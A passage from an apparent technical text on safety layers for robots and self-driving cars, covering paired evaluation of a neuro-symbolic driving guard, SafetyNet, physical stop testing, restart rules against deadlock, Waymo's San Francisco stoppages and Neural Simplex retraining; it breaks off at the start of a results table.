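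Calibration accounts for only part of the improvement over the simplest filter, which also used fewer car models. In a separate comparison, changing only the calibrated margin raised the share of safe drives from 83.0% to 87.6%. A larger fixed margin did slightly better than the adaptive one. The barrier function with eight models was the safest, and it is the better choice for a designer who can accept more corrections.

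The 90% guarantee covers only the prediction error for a single step, averaged over all the conditions in the calibration data. Fewer than 90% of drives may be safe, and in some situations the margin may be large enough less than 90% of the time.

In a further test, the calibrated bound held for 97.0% of individual steps but failed at least once in every 50-second drive. The errors were concentrated where they mattered most, when the car ahead braked, because the filter's main prediction assumed that car would keep its speed. When it braked at 4 m/s², its speed changed by 0.4 m/s in one step, more than four times the calibrated bound of 0.092 m/s. Many of these drives remained safe because an error beyond the bound doesn't always bring the cars too close.

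Even the guarantee for one step requires a margin about 1.8 times the adaptive filter's standard margin, because an error in the car's speed also changes the gap it needs. The simulation also gave the filter exact speeds and distances, which a real car would have to estimate.

Engineers could improve the calibration by recording the largest error in each complete drive, including hard braking, or in each full trip through a hospital's corridors. But lower risks require much more data. Nineteen test stops are enough for a 5% risk of exceeding the margin, while a risk of one in 10,000 takes 9,999 stops on the same floor with the same brakes. Calibration is therefore practical for deciding when a robot should start to slow down, but the final stop zone still needs worst-case figures for speed, reaction time and braking.

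## Measuring collisions prevented and progress lost

A threshold based on assumed losses and probabilities may still prevent too few collisions or waste too much time. Testers check this with a paired test, running the same policy over the same routes with and without the safety layer.

### The same policy, with and without the safety layer

Testers first freeze the policy, meaning they stop training it until they have run it both with and without the safety layer. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the safety layer or from extra training. In simulation they can also keep the starting position, traffic and random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) the same. The two runs still diverge after the first intervention, because a robot that reaches a doorway two seconds later meets different people. Testers therefore repeat each route with several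 seeds.

Suppose the hospital runs 200 simulated trips each way, with a time limit, and gets these results:

| | Policy alone | With safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a collision | 8 | 1 |
| Trips that ran out of time | 2 | 13 |
| Trips completed without a collision | 190 | 186 |
| Average time of completed trips | 60 s | 66 s |
| Share of driving time under the safety layer's control | None | 5% |

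Any one of these rows would be misleading without the others. A robot that never moves has no collisions, but it also completes no trips. The safety layer looks worse than having none if we count only completed trips, although it prevented seven collisions. The average time understates the delay because it leaves out the 13 trips that ran out of time. An intervention rate of 5% doesn't show whether the interventions were necessary.

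Because the trips are paired, testers can also compare individual trips. For example, the robot might complete five trips only with the safety layer and nine only without it. Replaying those nine with the safety layer on would show what kept the robot from finishing. A comparison of this kind showed that the safety layer on Musau and colleagues' small racing cars led to more collisions with one of the controllers.

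The routes should include some where the right response is to keep going, for example past a person standing well to one side. Without them, a safety layer that stops for everything scores well.

### A driving guard with five rules

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to a simulated car. The policy was TransFuser v6 (TFv6), which learned to drive by imitation and uses cameras, lidar and radar. They placed a rule-based guard between the policy and the car's controls without retraining anything.

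Each of the policy's commands consists of two numbers. One runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the other sets the steering. Five rules limit these numbers:

| Rule | When it applies | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Planned-path collision | A solid obstacle lies on the path the policy intends to follow | Throttle and brake |
| Speed limit | The car is going too fast for a city street | Throttle and brake |
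| Red light | The light is red and the car is running out of room to stop | Throttle and brake |
| Pedestrian | Someone is in the area ahead of the car or about to enter it | Throttle and brake |
| Steering stability | The steering command is too sharp for the car's speed | Steering |

The collision rule is the central one. A simple version would brake for anything inside a fixed box ahead of the car, including parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on a bend. The guard checks the car's planned path instead:

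1. It joins the policy's planned waypoints into a line that starts at the car.
2. It draws a corridor around this line and ignores everything outside. If the waypoints swing out to one side for a sustained stretch, the policy is probably steering around something, so the guard narrows the corridor to avoid blocking the manoeuvre.
3. It looks for obstacles in the corridor in two ways. One takes objects that the network has recognised and uses radar to add their speed. The other uses radar alone and reacts to any solid object, even a kind the network has never encountered. The guard applies whichever result is stricter.
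4. It calculates a safe distance with a formula similar to the RSS rule for following distance, and limits the throttle or applies the brakes accordingly.

At a red light, the guard uses the distance to the stop line to limit the policy's command. Suppose the line is 10 metres away, the car is travelling at 12 m/s and the guard is set to assume braking of 4 m/s². The highest speed from which the car can stop in time is √(2 × 4 × 10) = 8.94 m/s. The guard subtracts the actual speed and divides by a scaling speed, say 5 m/s, which gives a limit of (8.94 − 12)/5 = −0.61, or 61% braking. The guard would replace a command of 0.3 throttle with this limit, but leave a command of 80% braking unchanged. When it is uncertain whether the light is red, the guard applies a weaker limit.

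Finally, the guard changes the command to the nearest permitted one by solving a quadratic program like the one described earlier. This program is unusually easy to solve because each rule limits either the throttle or the steering, not both. The guard lowers the throttle to the strictest limit and trims the steering until it is within range. It can therefore slow the car or make it turn less sharply, but it can't steer around an obstacle. Engineers can always trace a correction to the rule that caused it.

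The guard depends on the policy because it takes both the recognised objects and the planned path from the policy's network. The radar check does not need the recognised objects, but it still relies on the planned path. If the policy plans a path around an obstacle and the car does not follow that path, the obstacle may lie outside the corridor until it is too late to stop.

### Results on unfamiliar and familiar roads

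The test routes came from the *Fail2Drive* benchmark (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair has a situation that driving policies normally meet in training. The other has the same road and traffic but changes one thing, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or a familiar obstacle with a new one.

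These changes lowered the success rate of seven learned policies by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. When the road was completely blocked, policies often kept following their lane instead of stopping to wait. The four strongest policies all failed when a wall blocked the road, though in most cases the wall had a picture of a road printed on it. A rule-based driver with exact information from the simulator succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

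Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded policy three times on each route, which makes 300 runs on familiar routes and 300 on unfamiliar ones:

| Measure | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success, unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, unfamiliar routes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success, familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score, familiar routes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Runs with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
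| Runs with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Runs with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Runs in which the car drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The last four rows almost certainly describe the unfamiliar routes, because TFv6 failed too few of the familiar ones to have had so many collisions. Timeouts also rose, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

On unfamiliar routes, the guard raised the number of successful runs from 212 to 244, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. The evidence about pedestrians is weaker. The number of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 19 to 9, but a difference that large would occur between 5% and 10% of the time if the guard had no effect. The 300 runs also cover only 100 different routes, so they contain less information than runs on 300 different routes would.

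The comparison also isn't perfectly paired, because the results for TFv6 alone come from the benchmark's public leaderboard and the researchers ran only the guarded version themselves. Both versions used the same network, so this probably matters little for the large differences, but the study can't show which individual runs the guard improved or made worse. Rerunning the unguarded policy on the same computers would have fixed this with little extra work.

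The guard helped when TFv6 accelerated towards a painted wall. It stopped the car because its radar check doesn't depend on recognising the obstacle. In another case, TFv6 planned a path into the oncoming lane. No safe command remained, so the guard stopped the car and the run ended in a timeout. A better outcome would have required a different path, which the guard can't produce.

### Is the driving score at fault?

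Success on unfamiliar routes rose by more than ten points, yet the driving score rose by only half a point. The reason is how the score treats delay. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

| Infraction | Factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 |
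| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Exceeding the time limit for a blocked situation | 0.70 |
| Driving too slowly, checked at each quarter of the route | Down to 0.70 |

A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops for the pedestrian halfway along the route and never moves again.

These factors allow a rough estimate of how many points the guard gained and lost, assuming the benchmark uses the same ones. The guard prevented collisions in about 10 runs with pedestrians, 22 with fixed objects and 4 with vehicles. If those runs had otherwise been perfect, this would have raised the average score by (10 × 50 + 22 × 35 + 4 × 40)/300 = 4.8 points. The actual rise was 0.5, so slow driving and unfinished routes must have lowered the score by about 4 points. On familiar routes, where there were few collisions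 to prevent, the score fell by 3.5. Slow driving and unfinished routes therefore seem to reduce the score by about the same amount on both kinds of route, but the guard prevents enough collisions to make up for it only on unfamiliar ones.

The success rate does not reflect most of this lost progress. With the guard, the car drove too slowly in 92.0% of runs and succeeded in 81.3%, so at least 73% of runs were both slow and successful.

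Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that the driving score is at fault, not the guard. They point out that a car that crashes late in the route can outscore one that waits for a gap that never opens, and they want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. The penalty factors support their argument. A car that receives the full penalty for slowness at every quarter of the route scores 0.7⁴ × 100 = 24, less than half the score of the car that hit a pedestrian, so the score is a poor basis for choosing a safety layer.

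But the score doesn't always favour reckless driving. Developers could improve their scores on long routes by stopping early, so CARLA later changed the way penalties add up. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) puts the average official validation route at about 12.4 km. Suppose a car hits one fixed object per kilometre on a 12 km route. It scores 0.65¹² × 100 = 0.6 if it finishes, but 7 if it gives up after 2 km. Quitting can therefore raise the score on a long route, although the same formula can penalise caution on a short one.

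The scoring formula also doesn't account for one weakness of the guard, which lowered the success rate on roads the policy already knew. On Bench2Drive, a separate benchmark of familiar situations, success fell from 99.0% to 94.8%. Slow driving alone doesn't count as a failure, so the guard must have caused something worse, probably timeouts.

Whether the guard improves the overall success rate depends on how often the car meets unfamiliar scenes. The guard raises the success rate by 10.6 points on unfamiliar routes and lowers it by 1.0 on familiar ones, so it improves the overall rate if more than about 9% of routes are unfamiliar. If the loss on familiar routes is instead 4.2 points, as on Bench2Drive, that threshold rises to 28%. Ordinary driving probably contains far fewer unfamiliar scenes. However, both thresholds treat a timeout and a collision as equally bad. Under the cost rule from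 the previous section, the guard would be worth having at a much lower share of unfamiliar routes.

The researchers are therefore right that one number can't represent this trade-off, but their replacement still combines collisions and delay. They rank systems by the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. Separate figures for collisions and delay would be more useful, along with the intervention rate, which the paper doesn't report.

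### SafetyNet in simulation and in San Francisco

An earlier system, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), had already used a similar design on public roads. Developed at Level 5, a self-driving division owned by Toyota, it combined a planner trained on 300 hours of human driving with a rule-based layer. The planner produces a short trajectory, and the layer checks whether the car can physically follow it, whether it obeys traffic rules such as red lights and right of way, and whether it comes too close to where other road users are likely to be.

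If the trajectory fails a check, the layer generates alternatives that follow the lane and either keep a steady speed, keep a distance from the car ahead, or make an emergency stop. It then picks the safe alternative closest to the planner's original trajectory. Unlike the 2026 guard, it can therefore replace the whole plan as well as slow the car.

The team tested the planner with and without the layer on recorded scenes, each 25 seconds long. Simulated traffic could brake for the car but otherwise kept to its recorded path. The results per 1,000 simulated miles were:

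| Event | Planner alone | With safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Collisions fell by 87, or 95%, from one every 11 miles to one every 217. Passive driving, in which the car was behind the human driver's position in the recording and more than 5 m/s slower, rose by about 63 events, or 29.5%. Vitelli and colleagues consider this trade-off necessary but also want to make the safety layer less conservative.

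The safety layer reduced uncomfortable braking because it also rejected trajectories whose acceleration changed too sharply, which smoothed out the planner's own harsh braking. Safety layers usually make a ride jerkier.

The figure of one collision every 217 miles, which would be terrible on a real road, is useful mainly for comparing the two versions of the system. It isn't comparable with crash statistics because the simulation counted any gap under 5 cm as a collision and the simulated traffic couldn't swerve.

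The planner often cut corners too closely, and it sometimes treated a bus as if it were the size of a car. The layer caught most of these errors, but in one simulated case, the planner had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about staying away from the line and relied on a prediction of the other vehicle's movement, so its fallback passed too close.

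With the layer on, collisions stayed low even for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that developers can safely deploy immature planners this way. But, as in the Idealworks trials, the combined system's results can hide a weak policy.

The team then drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The planner therefore did most of the driving in difficult traffic, but the test was too short to show how many collisions the layer prevented. At the simulated rate, a car with the layer would have only 0.7 collisions in 150 miles.

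Engineers can't responsibly repeat those miles with the override layer switched off, but they can save every trajectory it rejects and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it. This gives an estimate of how many interventions were necessary, although the estimate depends on how the simulated traffic responds.

Niendorf and Agon (2021) report in *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* that the learned planner later became the default on the company's test cars in San Francisco and Palo Alto. The system kept a light rule-based layer, which could, for example, make the car stop a minimum distance from a red light if the planner chose to stop closer. They give no updated collision or passive driving figures. In 2026 Guan and colleagues still listed safety assurance while driving and reproducible benchmarks among the open problems of learned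 driving.

### Testing the stop itself

In simulation the brakes always work as specified, so testers also have to check the real machine, starting with its stopping distance. They should measure it from outside the robot, for instance with a camera and marks on the floor, because the robot's wheel sensors read zero if the wheels lock and skid.

Recording when the brakes engage, as well as where the robot stops, helps engineers find out why a stop was too long. The hospital robot should need 1.40 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. Suppose it takes 1.55 metres. If the brakes engaged a tenth of a second late, the delay explains the whole difference, and the engineers should look at the sensors and software. If the brakes engaged on time, the robot slowed at only 0.88 m/s² instead of 1.0 because of the brakes or the floor.

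Testers then place obstacles in the robot's way. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, describe such trials with a park-cleaning robot, a waist-high machine made by Angsa that picks up cigarette butts and bottle caps from lawns. Existing test objects for industrial machines represent adults, so the safety experts made their own:

| Test object | Size | Reason for including it |
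|---|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | 100 cm tall, 4.5 cm wide at the bottom | Children use parks and may not recognise the danger |
| Squatting five-year-old | 50 cm tall, 30 cm wide | A low shape may be harder to recognise as a person |
| Hiking pole | 2 cm thick | Someone leaning on it could fall if the robot hit it |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | Chrome pipe, 1.1 cm thick | The robot could knock over the grill and scatter embers |

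All the objects except the pipe were covered in denim or a dark cloth that reflects little light. The robot's camera detected the objects in most cases but missed the grill leg at least once. The robot's certified safety system relies on a bumper and does not include the camera, so the robot has to touch something before that system stops it.

The experts therefore measured how hard the robot hits. They drove it at its normal speed of 0.3 m/s into devices that record force and give way like human tissue. When a person operated the robot by remote control, it went faster and exceeded the acceptable force. A bumper protects people only if something also limits the robot's speed in every operating mode. The emergency stop button worked immediately.

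These tests took place in November 2024 on artificial grass laid over concrete. When the robot moved to a public park in Munich the following May, the experts did not repeat them, because the robot had not changed. The surface was different, though, and braking on real grass or gravel may not match braking on artificial grass, so they should have repeated at least the stopping tests.

The Munich trial gives some idea of the progress lost by avoiding people. On a lawn with visitors, the robot collected 16 of the 23 pieces of litter that the experts had put down. It missed most of the rest because it kept away from people and skipped the ground around them. On a gravel area without disturbances, it collected all 15. Part of the difference comes from bottle caps stuck in the grass, and one run on each surface is very little evidence. Still, safety behaviour can make a cleaning robot collect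 less litter without causing a timeout, so developers should measure the area it skips.

The park trials did not test what happens when a component fails. To test that, engineers inject faults, which means causing them on purpose in a closed area with dummies instead of people. Ding and colleagues did this when they interrupted the radio link to their humanoid. For the hospital robot, a first set might be:

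| Injected fault | What the robot should do | What the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the scanner | Stop | Too long a wait before the robot treats the signal as lost |
| Keep repeating the last scan | Stop | A monitor that checks only whether data arrives |
| Freeze the policy's computer | Stop | A monitor that freezes along with it |
| Make one wheel sensor report half the true speed | Stop | A protective field that shrinks while the robot is moving fast |
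| Cut power to the motors | Stop with its spring brakes | A longer stopping distance than with motor braking |

The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. The hard case is a robot at full speed that loses its scanner just as a dummy reaches the edge of its protective field. Unplugging the scanner of a parked robot proves little about whether it can stop safely.

### What 300 trials without a miss show

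Suppose the hospital stages 300 encounters and the robot stops in time in every one. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, but it can't claim a much lower rate at that confidence.

This is an example of the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The rule is a shortcut for the formula in the first section.

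A 1% miss rate is not very reassuring. In the previous section's example, with one dangerous encounter a day, it meant a missed hazard about every 100 days. To show that its robots miss at most about one hazard every ten years, the hospital would need about 11,000 staged encounters without a miss.

If the robot misses once, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. One miss in 300 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 470 trials in total, with no second miss, to get back to 1%. The count restarts after a repair or retraining.

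The rule applies only to encounters like the ones in the test, so 300 trials with a denim-covered dummy don't show how often the robot would hit a chrome pipe. If the hospital divides the trials equally among ten kinds of obstacle, it has 30 of each, and the limit for any single kind is about 10%. It makes sense to run more of the trials with the obstacles that are hardest for the sensors to detect, and to record the remaining distance after every stop. A robot that stops 2 cm from a dummy has passed, but the testers should lengthen its protective field even if it never collides with anything.

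## Getting moving again, and training the policy to need fewer stops

A robot that passes its stopping tests also has to start moving again. If whatever triggered the stop stays where it is, a correct stop can leave the robot stuck until somebody comes to help. Better restart rules reduce this problem, and developers can also train the policy to trigger fewer stops.

### How a correct stop leaves the robot stuck

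Suppose someone parks a bed across the hospital robot's path, and the monitor stops the robot in time. The scanner then returns the same readings in every cycle. A policy without memory therefore keeps issuing the same command, to drive forward, and the safety layer keeps blocking it. The robot is deadlocked, even though both components are working as designed.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) describes a deadlock in a simulated drone. The drone's learned policy commands an acceleration, and a safety layer changes any forbidden acceleration to a nearby permitted one. In one maze, these corrections brought the drone to rest before a bend. Its lidar scan and next waypoint then stayed the same, so the policy repeated its command and the layer reduced it to zero every time.

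Users of ordinary robots have this problem too. MichaelT, who uses the Nav2 Collision Monitor, asked on a robotics forum how to get a robot moving again after the monitor stops it. The only way MichaelT had found was to send speed commands directly to the robot, which bypasses the monitor's protection while an obstacle is close.

In rapid stop-and-go, the monitor keeps switching between "stop" and "go". If a person stands exactly at the edge of the stop zone and the scanner scans 25 times a second, small measurement errors put the person inside the zone in about half the scans, so the monitor switches about 12 times a second.

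Protective fields that change with speed can cause a slow cycle of stopping and starting. The hospital robot uses a 0.69-metre field up to 0.75 m/s and a 1.76-metre field above that. If a bed stands 1.5 metres ahead, the short field is empty, so the robot sets off. When it is about to exceed 0.75 m/s, the safety layer switches to the long field, detects the bed and stops the robot. The layer then returns to the short field, and the robot sets off again. Designers can avoid this by letting the robot continue at 0.75 m/s, but not accelerate, when only the long field is occupied.

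Trautman and Krause described the freezing robot problem in 2010. A planner that predicts each person's movements separately, with growing uncertainty, can treat every path through a crowd as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. People can pass each other in narrow corridors because each makes room for the other. Trautman and Krause argued that the planner has to model this cooperation, and that better predictions of each person alone would not be enough.

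A monitor can freeze the robot by rejecting every path the policy proposes, even if the policy handles crowds well. Lower speed helps. At 0.3 m/s the hospital robot can stop within 10 cm, so it can creep towards a group and give people time to step aside.

| Problem | What keeps the robot from its goal | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | The same obstacle, command and veto repeat | Retreat, a new route or help from a person |
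| Stop-and-go | The monitor's decision flips back and forth | A restart delay and separate thresholds |
| Freezing | Every path past moving people counts as unsafe | Lower speed and a model of how people make room |

### Restart delays and separate thresholds

With a restart delay, the robot sets off only after its zone has been clear for a set time. A one-second delay requires 25 clear scans in a row. If the person at the edge of the zone appears in half the scans at random, the chance of that is about one in 34 million, so the delay stops the flickering almost completely. It adds a second to every stop, which hardly matters unless the robot stops very often.

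Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting have a similar effect. Suppose the robot stops when something comes within 1.0 metre and restarts only when the nearest object is more than 1.2 metres away. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 cm, a person standing at 1.0 metre would cause a wrong restart about once in 32,000 scans, or every 21 minutes. Combining this rule with the delay makes such restarts negligibly rare.

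But a stricter restart condition makes deadlock more likely. If someone moves a trolley from 0.9 to 1.1 metres away from the robot, the robot stays stopped, although it would not have stopped for a trolley at that distance. The gap between the thresholds should therefore be only a few times the measurement error.

Free space alone does not always justify a restart. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, partly because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. An officer may be holding traffic in front of an empty lane, so the restart condition has to include the officer's signal as well as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

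### Backing away and finding another route

If a stop zone blocks all movement, the robot can't leave it. The layer should instead check where each command would take the robot. If a bed is 30 cm ahead and the space behind is clear, reversing increases the safety margin, so the layer should allow it.

In *Bridging the Gap* (Goldsztejn and Brafman, 2024), the robot moves backwards whenever an obstacle comes within 30 cm. Its lidar scans all the way around it. A hospital robot with only a forward scanner could reverse into a patient, so it would need a second scanner before designers could let it back up.

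Retreating does not end a deadlock if the policy drives straight back to the same bed. The robot has to remember the obstacle, for example by marking the corridor as blocked on its map until a later scan shows it is clear. A planner can then look for another route.

It may be better to wait, though, because a porter could move the bed in ten seconds. Suppose the other route takes 40 seconds longer. A simple rule is to wait 40 seconds and then take the other route. If the bed moves within that time, waiting was the best choice. If it doesn't, the robot loses 80 seconds, twice what it would have lost by leaving at once. The delay is therefore never more than twice the smallest possible, even though the robot has no information about when the bed will move. The robot should not wait that long if it is blocking a stretcher.

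### How Neural Simplex returns control to the policy

In the original Simplex design, a policy that gave a dangerous command stayed disabled until a person switched it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) automates the switch back on and retrains the policy after its mistakes.

They tested the method on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s, which had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback does more than brake:

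1. It brakes the rover to rest as hard as possible.
2. It picks a random direction that is safe according to the distance sensors.
3. It turns the rover and drives that way.
4. If the rover gets too close to an obstacle again, the fallback starts over. If the rover reaches enough open space, the policy takes over.

The random direction helps against deadlock because the rover has usually moved by the time the policy regains control, so the policy receives different readings.

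The monitor takes control if the policy's next command would leave the rover without room to brake and keep a 0.2-metre buffer. At top speed, this happens when the nearest obstacle is less than 0.41 metres away. The policy gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres, which the rover can cover in five control cycles, was added so that the policy can't trigger the monitor again immediately.

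Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of return condition does not affect safety, as long as the policy never regains control in a state where the monitor would intervene. The monitor still checks every command, so a poorly chosen condition only wastes time.

This rule could waste a lot of time in a corridor. The rover is 0.2 metres wide and needs 0.81 metres of clearance on every side before the policy gets control back, which would never happen in a corridor narrower than 1.82 metres. With the same rule and a 0.3-metre buffer, the hospital robot would need a corridor about 5 metres wide.

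Phan and colleagues' other method suits corridors better. The software simulates the policy for a number of steps from the current state and returns control only if the monitor would not intervene during those steps. If the simulated policy drives at the same bed again, the fallback keeps control. But the simulation needs a reasonably accurate model of the surroundings, and moving people are hard to model.

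Frequent switching between controllers can also be a nuisance in itself. Goldsztejn and Brafman tuned their monitor to reduce both switches and dangerously close approaches. In 18 real trials, nine with their system and nine with a conventional planner, people had to intervene less often with their system, but it oscillated more because of the switching.

### Help from a person

After a collision or a sensor fault, the robot may be unable to determine whether it is safe to move, so it should stay stopped until a person has checked it. Requiring a manual restart after routine stops wastes staff time, and people who have to press a button 20 times a day will soon press it without checking the robot.

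A remote operator can help without walking to the robot, and one operator can serve many robots as long as they rarely need help at the same time. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots and one operator, who needs three minutes to deal with each request. This works well on a normal day, but if a fire alarm closes all the fire doors and every robot stops, the last one waits an hour.

This resembles the common-cause failures described earlier. The average number of requests is a poor predictor of the number after an event that affects every robot, and the same event may also keep the technician busy.

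### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes send requests to remote assistants to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the power cut produced more requests than the assistants could answer promptly.

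Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the first signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests began to rise well above their usual level at about 5 pm. Cars waited at junctions for answers, which added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving the car. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* gives a consistent figure of more than 60 cars moved by hand.

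Waymo says that some of the 1,593 came from ordinary traffic, congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, so they should not all be counted as safety stops. Its account does establish that some cars stayed at dark junctions to wait for confirmation. That wait was a deliberate precaution, but it differs from a collision monitor overriding a policy, and Waymo does not attribute the stops to such a monitor.

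Such a system can quickly become overloaded. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice SF, that it had about 70 remote assistants. If all of them were on duty, served only these 829 cars and took 30 seconds per request, they could answer roughly 140 requests a minute.

| Driving time between requests | Requests the cars would send without delays | Typical wait for an answer |
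|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83 a minute | About 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 166 a minute | About 1 minute |
| 2 minutes | 415 a minute | About 4 minutes |

In the last row, the cars would spend two-thirds of their time stopped. The real waits were probably longer for some cars, since not all the assistants would have been on duty and cars in other cities needed them too.

The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. She said that city responders had to move many of the stalled cars, but Waymo had told the regulator that it was aware of only two moved by first responders.

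Philip Koopman, quoted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, called the event an "operational management failure". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have. He also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator then has to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

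Smith has long argued that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. A level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a human taking over. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not, should arguably not count as level 4.

Waiting for help should not be the whole plan. A request for help needs a deadline and a default action, as a watchdog does. For example, a car that receives no answer within 30 seconds could pull over if the way is clear. A car in the middle of a junction may have nowhere to go, but this default keeps most cars from depending on a queue for help.

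Waymo can now reduce the number of requests by marking an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need less confirmation at dark signals. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Requiring fewer confirmations shortens queues but gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller, so it should check recorded crossings to see how often an assistant changed what the car did.

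### Robotaxis that stopped for other reasons

California's regulator, the CPUC, describes a stoppage event as one where driverless cars "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". This includes stops with many causes besides a safety layer, including several in 2026.

Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stopped Waymos at a traffic light. She sat through ten green lights before calling the police. The cause is unknown, but it could be a deadlock, a fault or a wait for remote help.

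In July, by contrast, cars were stranded partly because they lost power. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Better restart rules can't move a car with an empty battery. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the city's mayor then asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies.

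In November, Waymo paused its service in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping before deep water is sensible, but it leaves a car in the road.

Remote help has limits even when someone answers. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) explains that Waymo's assistants respond to specific requests and do not drive the cars directly. After a shooting, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way. A fleet also needs people nearby who can reach a stranded car quickly.

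### When a safety layer costs no performance

Restart rules shorten stops, but a better policy avoids many stops. Developers can train with the safety layer on, so that the policy learns how the two interact.

In principle, the safety layer need not lower the best performance the robot can achieve while obeying the safety rule. If the layer allows every command from the best policy that never breaks the rule, the robot drives exactly as it would under that policy without the layer.

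The argument depends on three conditions:

- The layer must not block any command that the best safe policy would use. A layer that blocks only commands with no safe continuation meets this condition.
- The comparison must leave out policies that gain time by breaking the safety rule.
- Training must actually find the best policy, which requires enough data and enough information about where the layer will intervene.

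Real safety layers seldom meet the first condition. The hospital robot's protective field keeps it out of a doorway it would fit through, and training cannot change that. The drone's safety layer also forbids some harmless accelerations. Even with the largest training set, the layer corrected about two-fifths of the commands, and Findeisen and colleagues note that a correction did not necessarily mean a collision was coming.

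The third condition matters because training with the layer can also teach the policy to rely on it. If the layer brakes before every collision and the policy receives no penalty, training does little to teach the policy to brake.

A policy that has learned to leave all the braking to the monitor no longer provides a second layer of protection, so anyone the monitor misses is in danger.

Goldsztejn and Brafman therefore train the policy first and tune the monitor afterwards, partly to keep the policy from exploiting the fallback too much. The alternative is to train with the safety layer active and penalize the policy for interventions.

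### Penalising the policy for each intervention

In Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex, the policy keeps proposing commands while the fallback drives the rover. The rover doesn't execute these commands, but the software simulates what each would have done and uses the result for training. A command that would trigger the monitor loses 20,000 points, and reaching the target earns 10,000.

They ran the system from 10,000 starting positions. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and drove for an average of about 16 seconds in each, which gave time for about 71,000 training updates. They then tested versions of the policy from the same 1,000 starting positions, ending a run whenever the monitor would have intervened:

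| Result per 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
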